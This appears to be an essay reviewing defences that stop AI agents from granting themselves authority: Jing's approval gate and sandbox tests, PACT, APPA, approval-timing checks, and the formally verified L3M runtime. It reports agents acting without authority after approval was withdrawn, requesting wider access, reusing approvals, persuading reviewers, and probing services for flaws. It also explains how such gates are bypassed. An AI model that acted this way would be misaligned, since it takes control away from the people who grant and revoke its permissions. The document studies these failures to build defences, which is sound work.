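Eight variants of the system, from no control to the full design with a sandbox, faced the cases they could accept. Five of the disguised actions could never have run on the test computer, so Jing left them out of the main results. The most comparable variants gave these figures:

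| Variant | Disguised actions that got through (of 117) | Ordinary tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Simple gate that checks command text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full design | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full design with the file check | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The result for the simple gate supports Anthropic's warning that a rule matching the text of a command is not a security boundary. The full design still accepts commands as text, so typed requests could not protect it fully. A variant that accepted only typed requests let through four of 18 disguised actions, but this sample is too small to show whether typed requests alone are safer.

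These figures assume that every "ask" is approved, as if by the agent itself. Jing chose this assumption to represent an agent working unattended. It puts the design at a disadvantage by removing the human approver, but real approvers may not do much better. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, testers approved more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

The 7.7% also covers only the disguised actions. Jing's separate "false allow" rate fell from 31.1% with the simple gate to 23.0% with the sandbox, consistent with 23 and 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Some of these were probably "ask" answers, where a careful person would have refused the operation.

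Jing traces the blocked ordinary tasks to a mismatch between the two layers. The gate let the agent use a temporary folder as well as its project folder, but the sandbox let it write only in its working folder. The gate blocked no ordinary tasks. A company could probably lower the 11.1% block rate by giving both layers the same list of folders.

### Models told only to ask first

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace the gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

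The 78.1% is less damning than it looks, because it appears to rest on the same self-approval assumption. Jing counted an action as run even when the model followed its instructions and answered that it needed approval first. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused outright, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its answers. The 78.1% therefore mostly measures how rarely the models refused, and Jing does not report how often they would have gone ahead without asking.

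The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against relying on instructions. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, so an agent that gets a refusal could try again for a different answer. Two of the models also asked for confirmation too often on ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 28% of its answers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%.

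### Four faults that design review missed

The tests exposed four faults in Jing's own system, none of which Jing had found by reviewing the design.

| Fault | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| A programming error made two kinds of typed request fail every time. | The system treated each failure as a refusal, so it looked stricter than it was. |
| The log lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once. | It lost 9.7% with two programs and 31.3% with eight. The repair stopped the losses but made each entry about 4.5 times slower to write. |
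| An approval covered the request but not the file. | In two of seven tests, an altered file ran and deleted a decoy. After the repair, none ran. |
| An approval worked more than once. | The system blocked only 77.8% of attempts at reuse. After the repair, it blocked all of them. |

Because of the last two faults, approvals in the design now cover exact bytes and can be used only once. At the 1987 workshop, Boebert's group had called the enforcement rules a solved problem and worried about certification instead. Yet two basic checks in Jing's enforcement program were wrong at first, even though the program was small and its author was looking for weaknesses.

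Two of the faults would not have shown up in ordinary statistics, because the broken requests looked like caution and a reused approval looked like any other approved action. Jing found the reuse only by submitting a used approval again and letting the action run. Such tests are risky. During one run without the sandbox, two of the commands reached Jing's live system and deleted a protected file. A monitor detected the change, and Jing restored the file.

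### How much credit belongs to separation of duty

The final version stopped 106 more of the 117 disguised actions than the version with no gate. The simple gate accounts for 64 of these, the rest of the full design for 15 and the sandbox for 27. Jing warns against crediting the whole improvement to the division of roles, because part of it came from the computer's own protections rather than the design.

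Each layer's share depends on the order in which Jing added the layers. The sandbox came last and stopped three quarters of what remained, but it might also have stopped many of the earlier 79. In a separate test, Jing ran the same commands with the real sandbox on and off. Turning it off changed 45 of 88 results from a refusal to an action that ran, and none changed the other way.

The gate also depends on the sandbox more than the table suggests. Jing assumes throughout that the agent cannot alter the gate, and the sandbox makes this true. Without it, an agent that got one forbidden change past the gate could use that change to rewrite the rules. The accident with the live system shows that this is a practical danger.

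The sandbox cannot replace the gate. With the file check, the system blocked 28 of 31 altered files and misused approvals (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%) without it, and the sandbox did not change that figure. A sandbox would not detect an agent swapping an approved script for another in the same folder. It would also let the invoice agent enter a false bill, since entering bills is the agent's job.

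Even the 79 actions that the gate and the full design stopped are weak evidence for separation of duty as accountants understand it. A warehouse clerk who confirms a delivery has seen the goods, but Jing's gate has no evidence of its own and only compares an action with written rules. Because of the self-approval assumption, the results also don't reflect human judgment. The experiment mainly measures the benefit of enforcing rules outside the agent, and doesn't test whether a second party with separate evidence would add much to that.

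### One author, one machine and a partly modelled sandbox

Jing designed the system, wrote its rules and tests, and ran the tests on a single Windows computer. The test cases stayed the same while the system reached its fourth version and the rules reached their seventh revision. Later versions were therefore tested on cases that had already exposed faults in earlier ones, and they might do worse on new cases written by someone else.

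Most of the sandbox results come from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing checked the model by running 94 disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. That rate is close to the model's 7.7%, but the five commands were not the ones the model had predicted. Three deleted files in the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and one gave an unreliable result. The fifth deleted a decoy that the sandbox should have protected, because the sandbox restricted deletion less tightly than writing.

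The tests also do not cover agents that work together. Jing quotes the security firm Kovrr's observation that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". In Jing's design, a second agent could not impersonate the gate, but it could write the file that the first agent asks to run, or persuade the person who answers an "ask".

The person who approves requests is the other untested weakness. Jing gave an agent a forbidden task with nobody available to approve anything, and the agent asked, unprompted, for wider access. The sandbox refused because it could not obtain approval. With a person present, the answer would have depended on how the agent made its case, and Jing notes that people can be persuaded.

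### Approving a single value

Jing's gate accepts or rejects a whole action, but a single action can mix safe and unsafe influences. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page should determine the text of the email but not the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, built PACT, which checks each value in a tool call separately. It records where every value came from and how far to trust it. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their trust levels, so the agent cannot make outside text trustworthy by passing it through another tool.

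A trusted procedure can issue a certificate that allows a value to be used despite one failed check. The certificate applies only to stated kinds of value and doesn't erase the record of where the value came from. For the invoice agent, the company's supplier register could certify the bank account number on an invoice as a place to send money, but the rest of the invoice would stay untrusted.

On AgentDojo, a public test that exposes agents to hostile text, PACT blocked every attack against the three strongest of five models. With PACT, those models completed 38% to 46% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 29% to 31% under CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps planning apart from untrusted data. The security result is weaker evidence than the usefulness result, because the undefended models already resisted 89% to 96% of the attacks. PACT also has to identify each value's role and origin.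 On 20 real tools, it got the role right 87.1% of the time and the origin 77.4% of the time.

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. For example, an agent told to write to the user's manager might pick the legal team's address from the company directory. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested 50 cases of this kind. A check of only where each value came from let all 50 through. Their system, IntentFlow, which also compares each value with a list of what the user asked for, stopped all 50.

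In a broader set of 200 attacks, IntentFlow cut the success rate from 50.5% to 12.0%. The 24 attacks that still worked all changed content, such as the subject of an email. None of the 134 attacks on values that set a call's recipient or target succeeded. But these results depended on a correct list of the user's intentions, which the tests supplied and a company would have to produce itself. Yang and colleagues found the same dependence in reviewer models.

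Few agents have such checks today. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three audited frameworks for building agents all control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call by default.

### Approvals that cannot outlive one call

An approval can also cover one whole call, as it does in Codex Auto-review. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks a call if it breaks a rule about secrecy or trust. An outside authority (a person, a program or another model) may then approve that exact call within limits the company set beforehand. The approval does not change what the agent may do next.

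No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. Without APPA, attacks succeeded in up to 69% of comparison runs. The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 tasks, 20 of them from a test suite of corporate tasks, so the absence of successful attacks is less conclusive than it would be across 1,320 different tasks.

When APPA blocks an agent, it also lists the permitted steps that could clear the obstacle. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed this help, one model's success on the corporate tasks fell from 88% to 35%, though still no attack succeeded. Showing a permitted route should also make people less tempted to get around strict rules, as managers in Murray's account did by handing out second identities.

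An agent can carry out the same action twice even if each approval works only once. Suppose a user confirms a transfer of $500 and the bank makes it, but the bank's reply gets lost. If the agent asks again and the system issues a new single-use approval for the same decision, the bank sends the money a second time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of the runs with a lost reply.

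Xu and colleagues solve this by keeping a permanent record of the person's decision and how often the agent has used it. Any new approvals the agent requests draw on the same allowance. In their tests, this prevented every duplicate, while ordinary single-use approvals prevented no duplicates that came with a new approval. The service that carries out the action must also recognise a repeated request, or a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second payment.

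Jing's tests check whether an old approval can be reused, but not whether an old decision can be used to get a new approval. Suppose the security officer adds a permission for the invoice agent to the permission table and removes it a week later. If a delayed retry could use the original decision to get a new approval, the permission would come back without anyone deciding to restore it.

### Checking at the moment of the change

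An approval can also go out of date between the decision and the action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to the approved script. The vendors have fixed all 17, mostly by adding a check of one particular fact.

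Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule that the service making a change must check the approval in the same indivisible step, so that nothing can happen in between. All the evidence must also belong to one approval. Suppose the security officer approves an agent's use of version 1 of a procedure, later approves version 2, and then withdraws the second approval. If a program checks separately that a live approval exists and that someone approved the current version, version 2, both checks pass even though the only live approval is for version 1.

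In one test, agents fixed a bug and then published the repaired code. The owner silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published anyway in all 12 runs without the final check and in none of the 12 with it. The check guarantees that result by design, so the agents' behavior after being blocked is more informative. In 11 of the 12 blocked runs, they followed their instructions and published to a separate test site for which they had permission.

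Another test shows why the check cannot be left to the agent. When an owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact without notifying the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs. When notified in time, it did so once. Capable models mostly stop when told that approval has been withdrawn, but an owner can withdraw it after the agent's last check. The full process, from the first check to the completed change, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

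Santos-Grueiro also gives a computer-checked proof that every change has a valid approval at the moment it takes effect. The proof holds only if every change passes through the check and the policy lists every fact that matters. The first requirement is also the first condition for a valid permission table.

A call can match a current approval and still produce the wrong result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. When the database records the payment, an automatic rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares the list with what the company approved. Here it would find the extra notification and undo both changes. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct result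 and stopped every incorrect one.

EffectMatch comes closest to Clark and Wilson's well-formed transaction because it checks the data a change leaves behind as well as the request. It works best on a database that can hold a change back. If a payment has already gone to another company's system, EffectMatch can only stop the steps that follow. The agent must not write the list of expected changes or report the actual ones, because it would then be approving its own work.

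A permission table suits this method well because the company keeps the table in its own database and the expected result of a grant is easy to state. The new table must equal the old one plus the one row the security officer approved.

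## L3M: a runtime that proves no agent grants authority to itself

At the 1987 workshop, Earl Boebert's group wanted a theorem prover to check Clark and Wilson's argument, even if only for a trivial system. Carson Eisenach and four colleagues at Amazon have proved that a working system follows comparable rules. Their paper of 30 September 2026, *L3M*, describes a runtime, the program that starts AI agents, carries their messages and decides what each may do. They wrote the runtime in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The theorems are about the code that runs, and L3M won't compile if a change makes one of them false.

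The paper cites a 1975 article by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder for separation of duties and does not mention Clark and Wilson. But its rules on who may grant what overlap substantially with E4.

### From a written grant to a tool call

A grant in L3M is a record of settings that serves the same purpose as an agent's rows in the permission table. The settings determine, for example, which internet hosts the agent may contact, whether it may run shell commands and whether it may start other agents. Suppose the company runs its invoice agent on L3M and wants it to reach the suppliers' portal but not the payment service.

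1. An administrator writes the grant. L3M stores it where the agent can neither read nor change it.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in the grant. A token here is a value inside the running program, not a password, and it carries its own limits. The network token contains the list of permitted hosts.
3. L3M offers the model only the tools that those tokens cover. Without a shell token, the model never sees a shell tool.
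4. The model asks the web tool for a page. The tool compares the address with the hosts in its token, and the code that contacts the internet compares them again.

If a supplier's email leads the model to call the payment service, the call fails at the fourth step because nothing the model reads can change the token.

Eisenach and colleagues proved that L3M creates a token at start-up only if the grant confers it. They did not prove that tokens cannot be forged, and instead rely on a check that runs whenever L3M is compiled. The check rejects code that creates a token outside the one module allowed to, or that reaches the operating system by another path.

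L3M's designers consider *Agent libOS* (2026) the system closest to theirs. It checks each operation as it happens against the agent's identity, permissions, task limits and budget. L3M also makes checks at run time, but its designers proved properties of the rules behind them as well. The proofs could matter for faults like the two in Jing's approval checks, because a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

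### Parents, children and a refused request

Three theorems concern the spread of permissions from one agent to another. In words:

- When an agent starts a child, the child's grant never exceeds the parent's.
- No agent issues a grant to itself.
- Every descendant's grant stays within the grant of the agent at the top of the tree, after adding the branches and mailboxes that belong to each agent in between.

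For the first, write g ≤ h if grant h permits everything g permits. L3M combines the parent's grant p with the child's role r by keeping only what both permit, written p ∧ r. The theorem is that p ∧ r ≤ p for every p and r. This is as simple as the fact that the overlap of two sets lies inside each of them, but it holds for the function L3M actually uses.

The paper proves that a grandchild can hold access outside the parent's stored grant, even when the grandchild stays within the child's grant and the child stays within the parent's. Each agent has its own branches in L3M's store of work, but its stored grant does not list them. A child can properly receive access to its parent's branches, so it can hold something that the parent's stored grant omits. The addition in the third theorem corrects for this.

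Suppose the administrator lets the invoice agent contact the suppliers' portal and an exchange-rate site, start other agents, and make up to 200 model calls. The invoice agent starts a helper called Matcher, and the agents then make further requests.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent starts Matcher with the exchange-rate site, the right to start agents and 50 calls | Allowed | The invoice agent holds all of this. |
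| Invoice agent starts a helper with the exchange-rate site and the payment service | Refused | It cannot reach the payment service. L3M refuses the whole request and does not trim it. |
| Matcher starts a helper with the suppliers' portal | Refused | Matcher lacks the portal, although its parent has it. |
| Invoice agent later gives the portal to a helper that Matcher started | Allowed | L3M checks the issuer's grant, not Matcher's. |
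| Invoice agent adds the payment service to its own grant | Refused | No agent grants to itself. |
| Invoice agent lends another helper 160 calls | Refused | Only 150 remain after the loan to Matcher. |

The fourth request is an example of why the theorem limits a descendant's authority to that of the agent at the top of the tree, and not to that of every agent above it. None of these agents can reach the payment service, much as a Kubernetes group cannot add to its combined permissions.

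If the administrator later grants the payment service to Matcher directly, the theorem about descendants no longer applies, because L3M does not limit what a person may grant. The invoice agent can instruct Matcher, so it may then be able to get payments released without any change to its own grant. The administrator may overlook this if they think of the grant as a decision about Matcher alone.

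The theorem limits the total budget. If a parent with a limit of L calls lends c₁, c₂, … and keeps m, then c₁ + c₂ + … + m ≤ L. The proof covers one batch of loans and would need further work to cover a whole run. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses signed tokens that a gateway checks before each action. A child's token must name the same action and resource as its parent's, expire no later, carry no larger a budget and allow fewer further delegations. Because the number of allowed delegations falls at each step, every chain must end. But these rules compare one child with its parent, so on their own they would let two children each receive the parent's full budget.

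### Tools that an agent writes for itself

An agent on L3M can add tools to its own set. For example, if the invoice agent keeps using model calls to compare bills with purchase orders one at a time, it can write a short Lean program that compares a whole folder. L3M checks the program in three ways when the agent next starts.

L3M first checks the program's form. Lean can run code while still reading a program, so before Lean processes the file, L3M rejects the features that allow this. It also rejects any building block that could bypass the tokens.

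L3M then checks the program's type, which describes what the code takes in and gives back. Here the type also lists which of the 11 available kinds of access the program requests. A program that contacts a website without listing network access does not compile.

Finally, L3M compares the list with the agent's tokens and offers the program as a tool only if the tokens cover everything on the list. The program runs with those same tokens, so it has the same access as the agent to the suppliers' portal and the payment service. An administrator can learn what the program may access by reading the list instead of the code.

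Eisenach and colleagues summarise the result as "Capability grows; authority does not", using "authority" to mean what the grant allows. They proved part of this, that every building block an accepted program names directly is an approved one. The claim that the checks together confine a hostile program is supported by argument and tests. It also depends on the parts of Lean that process the file, and no theorem rules out harm to the computer while Lean loads the file. An agent as persistent as OpenAI's might look for a flaw in those parts of Lean.

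Clark and Wilson would have objected to an agent running a procedure it created. L3M addresses their concern about unexamined programs by restricting each program to steps the agent could already take individually, though the program can still take a thousand of those steps before anyone notices.

L3M does not satisfy rule C2, which requires a procedure to leave valid data valid. A program's type lists which data the program may reach, but not what it does with that data. If the invoice agent could write to the ledger file, its program could unbalance the books while passing all three checks. To prevent this, a company would have to withhold write access to the file and have a developer build *Enter invoice* into L3M as a separate kind of access. Someone would examine *Enter invoice* once, and every program the agent wrote afterwards could change the ledger only through it.

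L3M partly fulfils Clark and Wilson's hope of moving work from certification to enforcement. A person examines a small set of fixed parts, and the computer checks each new program built on them, however often the agent rewrites it.

### Build files, builders and runners

Most code that agents write is not Lean, and its type cannot show what it will do. For such code, L3M offers ways to separate writing the code from running it.

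One concerns Makefiles, which list the commands that turn source code into a program. An agent that could edit a Makefile and then run it could run almost anything. In L3M, a person first has to read the file and "bless" it. L3M hashes the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the hash where no agent's session can write. It then runs the blessed file without taking extra instructions from the model. As with the approvals Jing tested, any edit to the bytes of these files cancels the blessing.

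A larger project can divide the work between two agents:

| Stage | Agent | Internet | What the stage can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Yes | Public lists of the packages the project needs, but not its source code |
| Build | Builder | No | The source code, to turn it into a program |
| Run | Runner | No | The finished program, read-only, and one new folder for output |

The builder cannot run the program it builds, so the parent of both agents passes it, identified by its hash, to the runner, which cannot change it. If an attacker's text takes over the builder, the builder can produce a malicious program, but someone else still has to run it. The parent is therefore the approver, and separating the two roles achieves little if the parent forwards everything it receives. Building also carries risk because many build tools run code from the project, and the sandbox has to contain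 that code.

L3M does not require anyone to use two agents, or to use a pattern for reading untrusted text that would suit the invoice agent. In this pattern, a program gives a supplier's email to a new agent that has no permissions, asks it one question about the email and converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". The email might take over the new agent, but it can influence the invoice agent only through which of the three words is returned, which carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. A wrong "yes" is still possible, so the answer should not decide a payment by itself.

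### Arguing with the reviewer

L3M lets an agent use a tool without review if L3M can undo the tool's effects or if a token limited their reach in advance. Such tools are "tame". L3M can undo a file edit because it saves the old contents first. It cannot undo a visit to a website, but the token allows only sites the administrator chose. A shell command meets neither condition, so by default L3M reviews every one.

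A reviewer model with no tools reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, then answers "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a tame alternative. The agent can keep the call, switch to the alternative or withdraw. If it keeps a call that the reviewer judged wild, it sends a defence, and by default the reviewer gets one more round. The call goes to a person only if the agent and reviewer still disagree. If no person is in the session, L3M rejects the call unless somebody chose in advance to approve such cases. A theorem establishes that no reviewed call runs without a "safe" verdict or a person's approval, given either during the session or in advance.

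Claude Code's reviewer never sees the agent's arguments, but agents in L3M are invited to argue their case to the reviewer. Eisenach and colleagues accept that the reviewer is fallible and treat the tokens as the real boundary. This is reasonable for web requests, where the token limits the damage if the reviewer is wrong, but shell commands have no such token.

### What the restrictions cost in completed work

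Eisenach and colleagues used Terminal-Bench to test whether an agent under these limits is useful, which the theorems do not show. Terminal-Bench gives an agent an isolated computing environment and an instruction, then grades the result with automated tests. The researchers chose 37 tasks that worked in their set-up and that a public run of Claude Code had finished in a median of an hour or less. Every variant used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task, with 75 minutes per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer.

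| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell, disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell, disagreements rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
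| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M, tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

The paper concludes that tame tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does. That is right for tasks solved at least once, but tame tools produced only 18 successful attempts, compared with 34 for the shell. This difference matters because an agent that can sometimes do a job is less useful to a company than one that usually can. Programs the agent wrote for itself raised the score by 2.7 points, or one task out of 37, although nobody had adjusted the instructions to encourage their use.

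Claude Code's large lead is harder to interpret. Eisenach and colleagues attribute L3M's higher token use to a lack of tuning, because L3M used about as many tokens with the shell as without it. That does not establish why L3M solved fewer tasks. Part of the gap may be due to internet access, which Claude Code's shell had and L3M's ordinary shell lacks.

The success rate was about the same with review, and differences this small mean little with 37 tasks. Each reviewed call took about 2.6 additional model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. Over a whole attempt, review increased calls by roughly 85% and tokens by 50%, some of them from the cheaper reviewer. Review rarely interrupted anyone. The reviewer and the agent failed to agree on 2.4% of reviewed calls. The agent switched to a tame tool in about 6% and withdrew in another 2%.

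The reviewer's first answer was "safe" about two thirds of the time. When it was not, about nine in ten second rounds ended in "safe". The agents may have supplied facts that the reviewer lacked, or they may have persuaded it without good reason. The experiment cannot show which, because it did not check whether the verdicts were correct and the tasks included no attacks. It therefore measures the overhead of L3M's review, but not how much protection the review provides.

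### What lies outside the theorems

Each theorem describes a single check, and none covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue, without proving it, that the checks work together. The theorems also do not establish that an action was wise, so an agent acting within its grant can still make a bad edit.

L3M also relies on code that it does not verify, including the Lean compiler, the Linux operating system, six small C files, Git (which stores all of L3M's records), three other utility programs and the service that supplies the AI model. The previously unknown flaws in Artifactory were in this kind of software, which everyone involved had taken for granted.

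An administrator can also use a setting called "wild" to give an agent an unsandboxed shell. The agent could then change its own grant or the ledger of all grants with one command, and only the review exchange protects them. The theorem that no agent grants authority to itself still holds for L3M's own procedures, but the agent could bypass those procedures through the shell.

The administrator can make poor choices without using "wild". L3M allows them to give one agent both private source code and access to any website, or to bless a harmful Makefile after a quick look. It also does not prevent secrets from leaking. An agent that can read a key can copy it into a file and publish the file wherever its grant allows.

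L3M would probably have made the Hugging Face attack harder, because agents that found someone else's credential could not have used it at a host their grants did not name. L3M's agents also cannot write to their siblings by default. But OpenAI's agents had permission to use Artifactory, and a grant that named such a service would have let them leave messages there and look for flaws in it.

### Is certification getting cheaper?

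L3M's designers proved properties of small checks rather than of the operating system, partly because proofs about whole systems have taken so much work. The usual comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it does exactly what its specification requires. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year, few companies could certify the software around their permission table.

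AI has quickly changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs are far too long to read. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their length in its title, and another writer put it at a billion lines.

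The two projects proved different things, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer. A grant service that gave every agent every permission could still pass such a test. The seL4 proof is much stronger, so dividing one cost by the other would exaggerate the saving.

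In February 2026, Theorem reported a more direct comparison from another project. It said AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with checked proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days of human effort, compared with the company's own estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. The hard work of deciding what to state had already been done for the textbook.

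Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that deciding what to state now takes the most effort. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their evidence is good. One AI system was given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). Its formal version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never be met, and the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals.

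Something similar could happen to a permission table. Suppose a company asks an agent to prove that no party can approve its own request, and the agent treats a request as a party's "own" only if the same name appears on the request and the approval. The theorem would be true and the proof checker would accept the proof, even for a system in which the invoice agent can start a helper and have it approve the invoice agent's requests.

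Kleppmann isn't worried about AI models inventing nonsense, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that the checker covers only the proofs. People still have to examine the definitions, the model of the computer and the checker itself, and users of Lean now consider whether an AI could have exploited a flaw in the checker. He wants people to name the properties they proved and what they trusted, instead of calling software "formally verified".

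L3M does fairly well by that standard. Its code is in Lean, so nobody had to write a separate model of it, a step where many AI-written proofs go wrong. Each main theorem has a label showing what it depends on, which the computer works out from the proof. The work on descendants' grants also turned up a mistake of the kind that worries Tolmach and Klaus. The obvious statement was false, and an administrator who relies on the theorem has to understand the replacement, which takes a paragraph to explain.

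The amount people must read is shrinking relative to the proofs, but it can still be large. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but the trusted part is still three times as long as all of seL4's code. People guided the writing of the specification, and the agents that searched for proofs had to work from the approved version.

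The same division matters if agents work on L3M itself. A change that breaks a theorem does not compile, so an agent under pressure to produce a working version could weaken the theorem's statement until its code compiled. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than that agent to hold the specification, under a separate grant. For a permission table, the specification would define when one party controls another and list the incompatible permissions. The security officer could approve both, much as he or she approves a new row, and an agent would need the officer's approval again to change either.
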